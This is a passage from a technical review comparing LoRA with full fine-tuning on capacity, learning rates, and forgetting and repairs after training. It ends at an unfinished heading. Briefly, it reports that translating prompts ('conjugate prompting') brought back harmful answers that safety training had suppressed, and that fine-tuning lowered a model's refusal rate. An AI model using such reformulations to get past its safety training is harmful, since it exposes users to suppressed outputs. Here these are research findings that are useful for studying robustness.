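An adapter with too few parameters can't store everything in a large training set. Thinking Machines tested when this limit begins to matter by training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on Tülu 3's instruction data and on part of OpenThoughts3, a set of long reasoning examples. It varied the adapter rank from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately for each condition.

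High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same loss throughout training, and it fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank LoRA followed the same line at first, then improved more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner it slowed. Thinking Machines concludes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on most instruction and reasoning datasets, as long as the adapter has enough capacity and covers all the layers.

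The article gives a rough way to estimate how much an adapter can store. Earlier work found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and language data usually have a loss of about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion trainable weights, so it could hold around 1.4 billion bits, enough to memorise roughly 1.4 billion tokens. Learning a general pattern should take less capacity than memorising every example.

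*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) broadly confirms the figure of 2 bits per trainable number, measuring 2.0 to 3.4 on a small model and 2.0 to 2.5 on Qwen2.5. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also found that an adapter's capacity is finite and rises with rank, although low-rank adapters could store more per trainable number.

Counting bits doesn't reliably show which rank a task needs, though. A rank-16 adapter on all the matrices of a 7-billion-weight model has about 40 million trainable numbers, which can hold about 80 million bits. Magicoder has 73 million tokens, so rank 16 should be about enough. Yet Biderman and colleagues needed rank 256 to match full fine-tuning's programming score on these data. An adapter with room for the training set may still learn from it more slowly, and a small difference in loss may matter more when a program has to run correctly.

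Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity than supervised fine-tuning. Thinking Machines estimates that the reward supplies about one bit of information per answer, while supervised fine-tuning supplies about one bit per token. In its reinforcement learning experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Hugging Face's guide to the Thinking Machines article reports the same result with SmolLM3-3B. That run also used reinforcement learning, so it doesn't confirm the result for supervised fine-tuning.

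### Does LoRA fully match the loss?

A larger study, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), found a very small but consistent gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA. They trained nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on four customer datasets, using 5,000 examples each and searching for a good learning rate for each method. Full fine-tuning had a loss equal to or below LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA still achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model.

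At fixed default settings, the average gap shrank from 0.008 in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest. A gap of 0.003 means full fine-tuning gives the correct tokens about 0.3% more probability on average. Thinking Machines might not have noticed a difference this small in its loss curves, so the two studies disagree less than "the same" and "72 out of 72" suggest.

O'Neill and colleagues also found that raising the rank beyond 64 brought almost no benefit. The loss at rank 8 was 0.006 to 0.010 higher than at rank 64, while the loss at rank 128 was at most 0.0008 lower than at rank 64. This test used a fixed learning rate and only 5,000 examples, so larger datasets could well require higher ranks.

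*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows more directly how much the learning rate can affect the comparison. It compared LoRA and full fine-tuning at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 training runs for each method. An initial test couldn't establish that the two were equivalent. With a learning rate chosen separately for each method, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, equivalent within a margin of one percentage point.

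### Learning rate, batch size and layers

Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models gave 9.8. For short runs of perhaps 100 steps, the factor may be closer to 15, because LoRA's effective learning rate starts low. No good explanation exists for the factor of ten. In one derivation, the factor is the width of the model's residual stream divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and α = 32.

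O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, near 0.001 compared with 0.00003. Part of the disagreement may come from the rates they tried, which were roughly a factor of three apart, so the best ratio could easily be off by that much. Their runs were also short, and they lowered the learning rate during training, while Thinking Machines kept it constant. A ratio of ten is probably a better starting point than a ratio of one, but a search is still needed.

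The learning rate is worth tuning carefully. In more than 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues found that LoRA and its variants were more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and that ordinary LoRA, when well tuned, matched or beat most of the variants.

LoRA may also handle large batches less well than full fine-tuning. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, Thinking Machines found that LoRA's loss exceeded full fine-tuning's by more as the batch size increased, and raising the rank didn't shrink the gap. This is probably because training a product of two matrices works differently from training one matrix directly. Both methods performed best with small batches, though.

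Newer results suggest that this penalty isn't universal. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) trained Gemma-3-1B on mathematics with rank-128 LoRA and a range of learning rates:

| Batch size | Best learning rate | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0002 | 20.00% |
| 64 | 0.00063 | 20.46% |
| 128 | 0.0011 | 20.32% |

The best accuracy hardly changed, but the best learning rate rose more than fivefold. At a fixed rate of 0.0002, accuracy would have fallen from 20.00% to 15.92% between the smallest and largest batches. An untuned learning rate can't fully explain the earlier result, though, because Thinking Machines also searched over learning rates. The two experiments used different data and measured different things. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that the best batch size for LoRA depended more on the size of the dataset than on the rank or the model, which might explain some of the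 disagreement.

Findings on which layers to adapt are more consistent. Thinking Machines compared two adapters of almost equal size on Llama-3.1-8B, one with rank 256 in only the attention layers and one with rank 128 in only the MLP layers. The attention-only adapter did clearly worse, and adapting the attention layers in addition to the MLP layers didn't improve results further. Biderman and colleagues also found that most of the benefit came from the MLP layers.

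One reason may be that the MLP layers hold most of a model's weights. Early in training, how learning from one token affects the prediction of another depends on how similar their gradients are, and the layers with the most weights contribute most to that similarity. An adapter that leaves out the MLP layers therefore can't closely imitate full fine-tuning. Storage capacity may also matter, since in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, MLP adapters held 1.5 times as much as attention adapters with the same number of trainable parameters, and more than four times as much in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Sun and colleagues found that early MLP neurons help form the signal for an instruction, which also suggests that adapting the MLP layers matters.

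### What equal loss shows

Equal loss on new examples of the training task is good evidence that LoRA had enough capacity and a suitable learning rate. The two models may still give different answers, because the loss is an average and they may do well on different tokens. Equal loss also doesn't measure how the models perform on text outside the test set. The RoBERTa models, for example, reached similar accuracy but differed greatly in how much they forgot.

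Loss is a useful guide to answer quality when little else varies. O'Neill and colleagues had another language model grade their tuned models' answers. Among runs that differed only in learning rate and batch size, lower loss went with better answers, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The relationship did not hold between model families. On some tasks, base Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but gave worse answers. The families also divide text into different tokens, so their losses per token aren't strictly comparable.

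Loss was also misleading in long training runs. It began to rise after about two epochs and was 40% to 120% higher on the harder tasks by the eighth, yet the grades stayed level or improved. A model that has become too confident in one person's phrasing can still write good answers. The grades warrant some caution, because O'Neill and colleagues built the training data to satisfy the same graders.

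In these longer runs, LoRA's grades matched or beat those of full fine-tuning, even though full fine-tuning had slightly lower loss in the one-epoch comparisons. The two methods also lost similar amounts of instruction-following ability on IFEval as training continued. For these datasets, LoRA and full fine-tuning seem close to equivalent, but showing this required the grades and IFEval scores. Thinking Machines' supervised experiments measured only loss, so they don't show how much each model forgot.

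## What is lost after fine-tuning, and whether it is erased

A model's average test score can stay the same after fine-tuning even though the model has lost some of its correct answers. Suppose it gets 700 of 1,000 questions right both before and after. It may have answered the same 700 correctly each time, or it may have lost 60 and gained 60 others. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters to someone who relied on one of the lost answers.

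### Counting lost and gained answers

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question. For N questions, they count

- forgetting: F = (questions right before and wrong after) / N
- backward transfer: BT = (questions wrong before and right after) / N

In the example, both are 6%. Backward transfer is an older term for the effect of later training on earlier tasks, and here it means gains.

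Most of the tests are multiple-choice, so some of the changes are luck. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a, lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. The forgetting to expect from chance alone is then

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

They subtract F_chance from F and set any negative result to zero. With four options and 70% accuracy both times, lucky guesses account for 10% of the questions, and F_chance is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. So about half of the 60 lost answers were probably lucky guesses, and the corrected forgetting is 3%.

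The formula treats guesses before and after training as independent. A tuned model may well repeat its base model's guesses. If so, chance changes are rarer than the formula assumes, and the true forgetting is somewhat higher. As a check, Harmon and colleagues ran the tests several times and counted only questions where a model's results agreed between runs. This measure was highly correlated with the formula's estimates.

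### Losses at each training stage

In the 2022 InstructGPT paper, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning from human preferences had made the model worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of commonsense sentence completion, and French-to-English translation. The researchers called these losses an "alignment tax". Mixing pretraining text into the training reduced them, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on the reading tests and translation.

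Harmon and colleagues tested nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 sub-benchmarks. Each pair is one model before and after a stage of training. They call forgetting below 10% low, 10% to 20% moderate, and above 20% high. The table gives some of their results. The last column covers mathematics problems that aren't multiple-choice, mostly from competitions.

| Training | Resulting model | Forgetting | Gains | Gains in mathematics |
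|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.2% | 11.0% | 18.7% |
| Base to instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8% | 11.4% | 11.8% |
| Base to reasoning | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.3% | 15.4% | 49.2% |
| Base to reasoning | QwQ-32B | 5.4% | 10.3% | 54.8% |
| Instruct to reasoning, little data | s1.1-32B | 3.9% | 6.2% | 32.2% |
| Instruct to reasoning, much data | OpenThinker2-32B | 2.9% | 5.3% | 37.5% |
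| Instruct to reasoning, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small gain in average accuracy hid losses on individual questions. Accuracy, corrected for guessing, rose from 54.5% to 55.1%, but about a tenth of the answers changed from right to wrong, and about a tenth changed from wrong to right.

Forgetting was mostly low to moderate when training started from a base model, and the largest gains were in mathematics and logic. Larger models generally forgot less. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, instruction tuning caused 13.0% forgetting at 3 billion weights and 8.4% at 32 billion. For most of the instruct models, these figures also include the effects of preference training.

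The largest losses were often in a category called "culture", where the loss was 25.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This category contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so it is weak evidence that instruction tuning damages cultural knowledge in general.

When developers trained instruct models further on large datasets, forgetting ranged from 1.3% to 17.7%, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained it. This range excludes a mathematics model with 28.8% forgetting, which they list in this group but which probably belongs elsewhere, because its starting scores match those of the base Llama model. Broad training data seemed to help, since models trained only on code forgot the most. They saw no consistent difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the models differed in so many other ways that a moderate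 difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Narrow training on instruct models

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found much heavier losses. They compared 19 fine-tuned models with the instruction-tuned models from which training had started. Sixteen were popular public models, eight specialised in mathematics and eight in programming. The researchers trained the other three themselves to estimate the nutritional content of meals, changing all the weights.

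Scores for general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points across 11 equally weighted measures. The two measures from the nutrition models each fell by more than 75 points. Without them, the average loss is 23.7 points.

The nutrition models show how narrow training can do this. They were trained for ten epochs on 40,000 meal descriptions in English. The prompt told the model to say so if the input wasn't food, but the training data contained only meals. Qwen3-8B recognised 99.6% of non-food inputs before training and 10.7% afterwards. One tuned model responded to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate. When the meal descriptions were in other languages, the three tuned models answered in the right language 1.9% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the original models.

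These results are compatible with the low forgetting that Harmon and colleagues found, because a model can keep most of its knowledge while no longer reliably following the prompt. Four of the eight mathematics models appear in both studies, and Harmon and colleagues measured only 2.6% to 8.4% forgetting in them. They mostly tested knowledge or reasoning, while Tang, Hua and colleagues tested whether the mathematics models followed format instructions and introduced an answer in the language of the question.

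Their remedy, SFT-as-context, leaves both models unchanged:

1. The fine-tuned model answers the request.
2. The parent model receives the request, this answer, and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors.
3. The parent model writes the final answer.

The table shows average scores for some of the abilities.

| Test and group of models | Parent | Fine-tuned | SFT-as-context |
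|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, mathematics models | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval), mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Questions in a conversation, programming models | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Recognising non-food inputs, nutrition models | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

A second attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the models received their own first answers as context, the nutrition models recognised only 17.9% of non-food inputs, and the parent models' estimates for English meals stayed about as inaccurate as before.

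The method is useful when a developer can run two models for every request. It shows that much of a specialist's advantage can pass to another model through the text of the specialist's answer, but not that the fine-tuned models kept their old abilities, because the parent model, which was not fine-tuned, writes the final answer.

### Erased or harder to reach

A model that stops answering a question correctly may have lost the information it needs, or may still have it but no longer use it for that prompt. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish the two, but some of their results point to the second. Models further pretrained on code seemed to forget far more when the prompt contained no worked examples, partly because they answered ordinary questions with code. When the options were numbers, some code-trained reasoning models gave the number instead of the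 option's letter.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed a general explanation. A prompt rarely states exactly what kind of task it belongs to, so the model has to infer this. Fine-tuning may make it too ready to infer the fine-tuning task. In a simple version with two tasks, the weight g that the model gives to the fine-tuning task is

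g = α·p_new / (α·p_new + (1 − α)·p_old)

where α is how common the model expects the fine-tuning task to be, and p_new and p_old are how likely the prompt would be under each task.

Suppose a prompt is 20 times as likely under the old task. If α is 10%, g is under 1%, and the model does the old task. If fine-tuning raises α to 99%, g becomes 83%, and the model does the wrong task, even though it can still do the old one as well as before. A prompt 10,000 times as likely under the old task would bring g back to 1%.

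To test whether fine-tuning erases abilities, Kotha and colleagues used a method they call conjugate prompting. They changed prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same ability, for instance by translating them into another language and translating the answers back. Instruction tuning had weakened the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, and training on code had weakened reasoning ability. Conjugate prompting recovered some of both. It also brought back harmful answers that safety training had suppressed. Since conjugate prompting doesn't change the weights, those abilities must have survived fine-tuning in some form.

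Describing the meals in other languages didn't help the nutrition models, which kept answering in English. But Tang, Hua and colleagues put each description inside the English template used in training, so the prompts still looked much like the training data. The result fits the theory, although it also shows how hard it can be for an ordinary user to write a prompt that avoids the effect.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used short retraining instead of new prompts. The researchers trained a model on biographies of invented people, then on questions about one group of them, and then about another group. Early in this last stage, accuracy on the first group collapsed. Retraining briefly on half of the first group's questions restored nearly all of the accuracy on the other half. The retraining didn't include the facts needed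 for the other half, so the model must have kept them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost task alignment, their term for the connection between its knowledge and the task.

Both studies show that performance can collapse while the underlying ability stays largely intact, but they can't show that this is always true. If a new prompt or a little retraining fails to bring an ability back, the ability may be gone, or it may need a better prompt.

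### Repairs to the weights

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, tried to remove the damaging part of a weight change after training. They fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested each of the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Across the 126 combinations of model and benchmark, scores fell by at least 3 points in 30, rose by at least 3 in 55 and changed less in 41. Thirteen of the 14 models scored lower on at least one benchmark. In the worst case, training Qwen on medical questions reduced its accuracy in school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%.

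Their repair applies singular value decomposition to the difference between each tuned matrix and the original. It keeps the strong components and discards the rest, on the theory that the weak ones are mostly noise that training had no reason to remove. For a square matrix,

W_repaired = W_base + Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, summed over σᵢ > 2.858 × median(σ)

The cut-off comes from a theoretical result about separating a low-rank signal from random noise, so the method needs no data or further training.

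On average, the repair reversed 80.9% of the damage while keeping 73.1% of the incidental gains on other benchmarks and 97.3% of the accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Where the damage was worst, it reversed 87.6% of the loss, which would bring the mathematics score back to about 82%. Training on pronoun puzzles had also lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests from 88.0% to 75.5%, and the repair raised it to 84.0%.

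A single set of weights can therefore hold both the new skill and most of the old abilities. But the evidence that the weak components in particular caused the damage is less convincing, because a much simpler method, which moves every weight part of the way back to its original value, reversed 76.3% of the damage and did slightly better on the most severe cases. The spectral method had a clearer advantage in keeping incidental gains, of which the simpler method kept only 55.8%.

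LoRA and full fine-tuning may do damage in different ways. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, caused forgetting, but these appeared mainly under LoRA. Abro and Tahir repaired fully fine-tuned models, so their explanation does not necessarily conflict with that finding.

Moving weights part of the way back toward their original values doesn't always work. Harmon and colleagues found that it slightly improved OpenThinker-7B, whose weights had changed by only 1.8% relative to their original size. OpenThinker3-7B's weights had changed by about 20%, and averaging them with its parent's produced a model that often repeated itself without reaching an answer. This repair is probably safest when the weights have changed little.

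Any repair that uses the original weights may also be putting back information that the tuned model had lost. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, offer somewhat better evidence on this point, because they left the tuned weights frozen. They added a small side network, about 0.13% of the model's size, that reads the model's internal states and corrects the last one before the output layer:

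h_repaired = h + λ(x)·c

Here h is the model's final internal state, c is the correction, and λ(x) is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt x. Training pushed the gate towards 1 for general prompts and towards 0 for prompts from the fine-tuning task.

A second network learned to generate the side network's weights. Its input is a record of how fine-tuning changed the model's internal states on 150 general prompts, so it can produce a repair for a new model without training on that model. Tang, Wang and colleagues tested it on models fine-tuned with LoRA on three tasks that were not in its training data. The repair raised the models' average general score from about 82% to 93.4% of the base models' score, and the models kept 99.5% of their performance on the fine-tuning task.

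Models lost the most on tasks that required them to write out a solution. For comparison with the table, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.3 in mathematics and 63.8 in programming (MBPP).

| Fine-tuning task | Mathematics: tuned | Mathematics: repaired | Programming: tuned | Programming: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying legal clauses | 3.6 | 39.4 | 28.8 | 41.8 |
| Classifying voice commands | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 23.2 |
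| Reading comprehension | 33.4 | 40.1 | 58.8 | 56.8 |

The side network has fewer than 10 million weights, so it is unlikely to contain everything needed to raise a mathematics score from 0 to 36. Most of that ability had probably survived in the tuned model. But Tang, Wang and colleagues trained the side network on labelled examples of general tasks, and the repaired models beat the base model on some multiple-choice tests, once by 14 points, so some of the improvement must be new learning. The incomplete recovery in programming could mean that part of the ability was erased, or only that this repair failed to restore it.

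### New facts in the training examples

Fine-tuning can also add facts, as Raghavendra and colleagues found with recent news. Doing so may make the model less reliable about what it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by training Google's PaLM 2 on short factual questions. They first asked the base model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and sorted the facts into four groups:

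- highly known: the model's most likely answer is always right
- maybe known: its most likely answer is sometimes right
- weakly known: its most likely answer is never right, but random sampling sometimes produces the right one
- unknown: it never gives the right answer

They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data while keeping the total number of examples the same. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others. As it did learn them, it made more mistakes on test questions about facts it had known before. A simple linear formula described the results well:

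accuracy ≈ β₀ + β_known·(N_known/N) + β_unknown·(N_unknown/N)

N is the size of the training set, and N_known and N_unknown are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. β_known was positive and β_unknown was negative, so each unknown fact learned was associated with slightly lower accuracy elsewhere.

The model learned the unknown facts last, so stopping training early avoided most of the harm. Removing those facts from the data did too. Training only on highly known facts was not the best choice, because the model needed some "maybe known" examples to handle such facts well in the test.

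One explanation is that a model repeatedly trained on these examples, whose answers nothing in its memory supports, may learn to make plausible guesses. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) supports this. On questions outside their knowledge, models tended to imitate the answers to unfamiliar questions in their fine-tuning data. If those answers admitted uncertainty, the models more often did the same.

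Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that fine-tuning on obscure facts made models less accurate than fine-tuning on well-known ones, even when all of the facts had appeared in pretraining. They suggest that obscure examples teach a model to rely on general associations, such as a typical answer for that kind of question, instead of recalling the specific fact.

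This matters for instruction tuning because stronger models now write many of the example answers and may include facts that the model in training can't already recall. The experiments used short questions with a single answer, so it is uncertain how large the effect is in a broad mixture of long answers. Before training, developers can at least check whether the base model can recall a sample of the facts.

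In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge from Token and Parameter Levels*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama models fine-tuned on 1,920 factual questions did up to 14% worse than models fine-tuned on 240. Up to 90% of the weight changes contributed nothing to the models' knowledge. Undoing such changes improved the models' answers, so some of the apparent loss was reversible even for individual facts.

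## How learning rate, optimizer and trainable weights affect forgetting

In some experiments that included lower learning rates, full fine-tuning learned as much as LoRA and forgot less. The belief that LoRA forgets less comes largely from earlier work by Biderman and colleagues, who compared the two methods at the learning rates that worked best for the new task.

### The original comparison

Biderman and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama-2-7B for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs with full fine-tuning and with each LoRA rank. The LoRA adapters covered all layers, with α set to twice the rank. For each method, they first searched for the learning rate that gave the best score on the new task.

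HumanEval measures programming with 164 problems in which the model writes a short Python program that must pass tests. Retained ability is the average score on the three general tests, where guessing would give about 0.33. The table shows results for models tuned on Magicoder's programming questions.

| Method | HumanEval after 4 epochs | Retained ability after 4 epochs | Retained ability after 16 epochs |
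|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.358 | 0.652 | 0.609 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.417 | 0.632 | 0.509 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.498 | 0.631 | 0.517 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.470 | 0.512 | 0.414 |

Full fine-tuning reached its best HumanEval score, 0.497, after 8 epochs. LoRA at rank 256 reached about the same score after 4 epochs and kept much more of the model's earlier ability, with a retention score of 0.631 compared with 0.446 for full fine-tuning. On these data, rank 16 fits the claim that LoRA learns less better than rank 256 does, since it kept nearly all of the earlier ability for several epochs but stayed well behind in programming.

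After 16 epochs, the fully tuned model scored only a little above chance. Few developers would train for that long, so the difference is probably smaller in ordinary use.

When trained on raw Python code, LoRA also retained slightly more ability than full fine-tuning at a similar HumanEval score, but it needed five times as much data. LoRA with rank 256 scored 0.224 on HumanEval after 20 billion tokens, with a retained ability of 0.617. Full fine-tuning scored 0.218 after only 4 billion tokens, with a retained ability of 0.599. By 20 billion tokens, its HumanEval score had risen to 0.263 and its retained ability had fallen to 0.545.

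Full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 256 nearly tied when trained on MetaMathQA. Their best scores in school mathematics were 0.642 and 0.634, and their retained abilities after 16 epochs were 0.559 and 0.567. Full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off earlier in training, scoring 0.641 against 0.625 when both had a retained ability of 0.599. On raw web pages about mathematics, full fine-tuning learned far more (0.293 against 0.202 after 20 billion tokens) and forgot no more.

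Biderman and colleagues also tuned models on Tülu-v2-mix, the general mixture of 326,000 examples, which is closer to ordinary instruction tuning. GPT-4 graded the models' answers in 80 short conversations. The base model scored 2.74. After two epochs, full fine-tuning scored 5.83 and the three LoRA models scored 5.60 to 5.79, all within the margin of error. Retained ability was also similar, at 0.660 for full fine-tuning and about 0.65 for LoRA. LoRA forgot less only after six epochs, when retained ability was 0.657 for LoRA at rank 16 and 0.621 for full fine-tuning.

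Ghosh and colleagues found, at a single learning rate, that full fine-tuning on the same mixture damaged a model's answers. When Biderman and colleagues used a rate of 0.000005 for full fine-tuning and one 20 times higher, 0.0001, for LoRA, the difference in answer quality disappeared. They didn't look for copied phrases, so that part of the earlier finding remains untested.

Neither weight decay nor attention dropout, two standard ways of limiting overfitting, reduced forgetting on the programming data. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, which doesn't keep them near their pretrained values, so its result isn't very surprising. Attention dropout randomly switches off parts of the attention layers during training. LoRA also kept more variety in the model's output than full fine-tuning did. When each model wrote 50 programs per problem, the base model produced the largest number of distinct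 programs, the fully tuned model produced the smallest, and LoRA was in between.

### Trying several learning rates

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, tuned Llama-2-7B on MetaMathQA for one epoch, following much of Biderman and colleagues' design. They tried four learning rates for each method and compared checkpoints from throughout training at every rate, not only the runs that learned most. For every LoRA checkpoint, there was a fully tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten no more. These fully tuned models were trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam that Meta also used to pretrain Llama-2.

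Liu and colleagues consider their results compatible with the earlier ones. When they kept only the learning rate that gave each method its best mathematics score, they too found that LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. At lower rates, full fine-tuning learned more than LoRA and forgot less. Lowering the rate made full fine-tuning "learn less and forget less", which produced trade-offs that the original comparison had left out.

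In Biderman and colleagues' search for learning rates, full fine-tuning came within 10% of its best score at two other rates in programming and three in mathematics, while LoRA didn't do so at any other rate they tried. This suggests that a developer can change the rate for full fine-tuning with little loss of learning, and may be able to reduce forgetting by doing so.

The choice of optimizer probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Biderman and colleagues used a version of Lion, which Liu and colleagues group with Adam because both take steps that depend largely on the sign of each weight's gradient.

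Liu and colleagues' evidence against LoRA is narrower than their general conclusion. They list LoRA settings only for mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. LoRA's clearest advantage was in programming, so showing that a lower learning rate removes it would require repeating the comparison there. Developers also need to measure forgetting to find the better checkpoints. If they choose the learning rate only by the score on the new task, they may still find that LoRA forgets less.

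### Curvature and the direction of a weight change

A change to the weights can do much more damage in some directions than in others. Liu and colleagues describe this with an approximation for small changes. After long pretraining, the pretraining loss should be close to a local minimum, where its slope is nearly zero. The rise in that loss after fine-tuning is then about

forgetting ≈ ½ dᵀHd

Here d lists the changes to all the weights, and H is a matrix describing how the loss curves around the pretrained weights. Along a single direction with curvature h, the formula becomes ½ × h × distance².

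Moving the weights 0.1 along a direction of curvature 100 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1², or 0.5. The same move along a direction of curvature 1 raises it by 0.005. Doubling the distance quadruples either increase. A model's sharpness is its curvature in the steepest direction, or a similar measure of how quickly the loss rises when the weights move.

The number of trainable weights therefore doesn't determine how much a model forgets. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and cause little forgetting if the changes lie mostly along flat directions. Even a rank-1 update can cause a lot of forgetting if it lies along a steep direction, and intruder dimensions may be an example of this.

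For a single weight matrix, Liu and colleagues simplify the formula further:

forgetting ≈ ½ × average of ‖ΔW·x‖²

ΔW is the change to the matrix, x is an input the matrix receives when the model reads pretraining text, and the bars denote length. A change causes little forgetting if it barely affects the matrix's output on that text. The approximation holds only near the pretrained weights, so it doesn't apply to a model whose weights have changed so much in training that it collapses.

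### Matching the pretraining optimizer

Liu and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2 model, with about 123 million weights, on 8 billion tokens of web text, once with AdamW and once with Muon, a newer optimizer that makes the update to each weight matrix about equally strong in all its directions. They then fully fine-tuned both models with each optimizer on Alpaca, MetaMathQA and Magicoder. In every case, the optimizer used in pretraining gave the better trade-off between learning the task and forgetting. Plain gradient descent could learn the tasks reasonably well but forgot much more.

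Their explanation is that an optimizer shapes the inputs that reach each matrix. Adam tends to produce sparse inputs, in which a few numbers are large and most are near zero, and Adam's own updates change the matrix's output less for such inputs. If an update changes every weight in one row of a matrix by 0.001, up or down, the row's output can change by at most 0.001 times the sum of the absolute values of the input's entries. For an input with one entry of 1 and 99 zeros, that sum is 1, so the output changes by at most 0.001. An input with 100 entries of 0.1 has the same Euclidean length, but its sum is 10, so the output can change by up to 0.01.

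Liu and colleagues found sparser inputs in models trained with AdamW than in those trained with Muon. They also prove that fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer gives a nearly optimal trade-off under certain assumptions, some quite strong. In their theory, LoRA with AdamW does not match AdamW pretraining, because AdamW then updates two small matrices instead of the weight matrix W.

The finding could matter more as developers adopt Muon for pretraining, because fine-tuning those models with AdamW may cause unnecessary forgetting. But the GPT-2 model trained with Muon in both stages did slightly worse in mathematics after fine-tuning than the one trained with AdamW throughout, even though it had started with a lower loss on all three tasks.

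One possible reason is that Muon memorises more readily. Liu and colleagues trained models on text after shuffling about half of the passages, so that a model could reproduce those only from memory. Given 128 tokens of shuffled text, the Muon model recalled the next token in 65.0% of tests and the AdamW model in 55.8%. On ordinary text, the Muon model did slightly worse, at 88.9% against 90.1%. Liu and colleagues had no suitable Muon-pretrained model at the 7-billion-weight scale, so their evidence that Muon-pretrained models should be tuned with Muon comes only from GPT-2.

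### More forgetting at the same loss

Rofin and colleagues found that, at any given fine-tuning loss, models trained at higher learning rates had lower scores for general ability. The extra forgetting therefore wasn't simply a result of the models learning more. They trained their four small models on the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH, a set of human preferences between assistant responses. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up so that its schedule wouldn't affect the comparison.

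The higher learning rates also changed the models' internal features more. Rofin and colleagues ran the base and tuned models on the same text and found the main directions along which each model's residual stream varied. They then calculated the average angle between the two sets of directions, which is zero if both span the same space. At equal loss, the angle was larger for models trained at higher rates, and most of this difference appeared early in training.

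To find out why, they examined the path of individual steps during the first 100 steps of training. Along each step, the angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, but the loss fell by less and less. Suppose that a step of size a causes a drift of 0.05a and lowers the loss by 0.10a − 0.02a². The results for two step sizes would be:

| Step size | Drift | Fall in loss | Drift per unit of loss |
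|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.833 |

Doubling the step size raises the drift per unit of loss reduction by a third. If every step followed the same formula, lowering the loss by 0.24 would take three small steps with a total drift of 0.15, or two steps of twice the size with a total drift of 0.20.

The argument depends on drift from separate steps adding up. In a real model, a later step can partly undo an earlier one, so the example explains the pattern but doesn't predict its size. Rofin and colleagues also compared models by their loss on the training examples, not on new ones, so they don't claim to know which learning rate best balances forgetting against performance on new requests.

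### How small the learning rate can be

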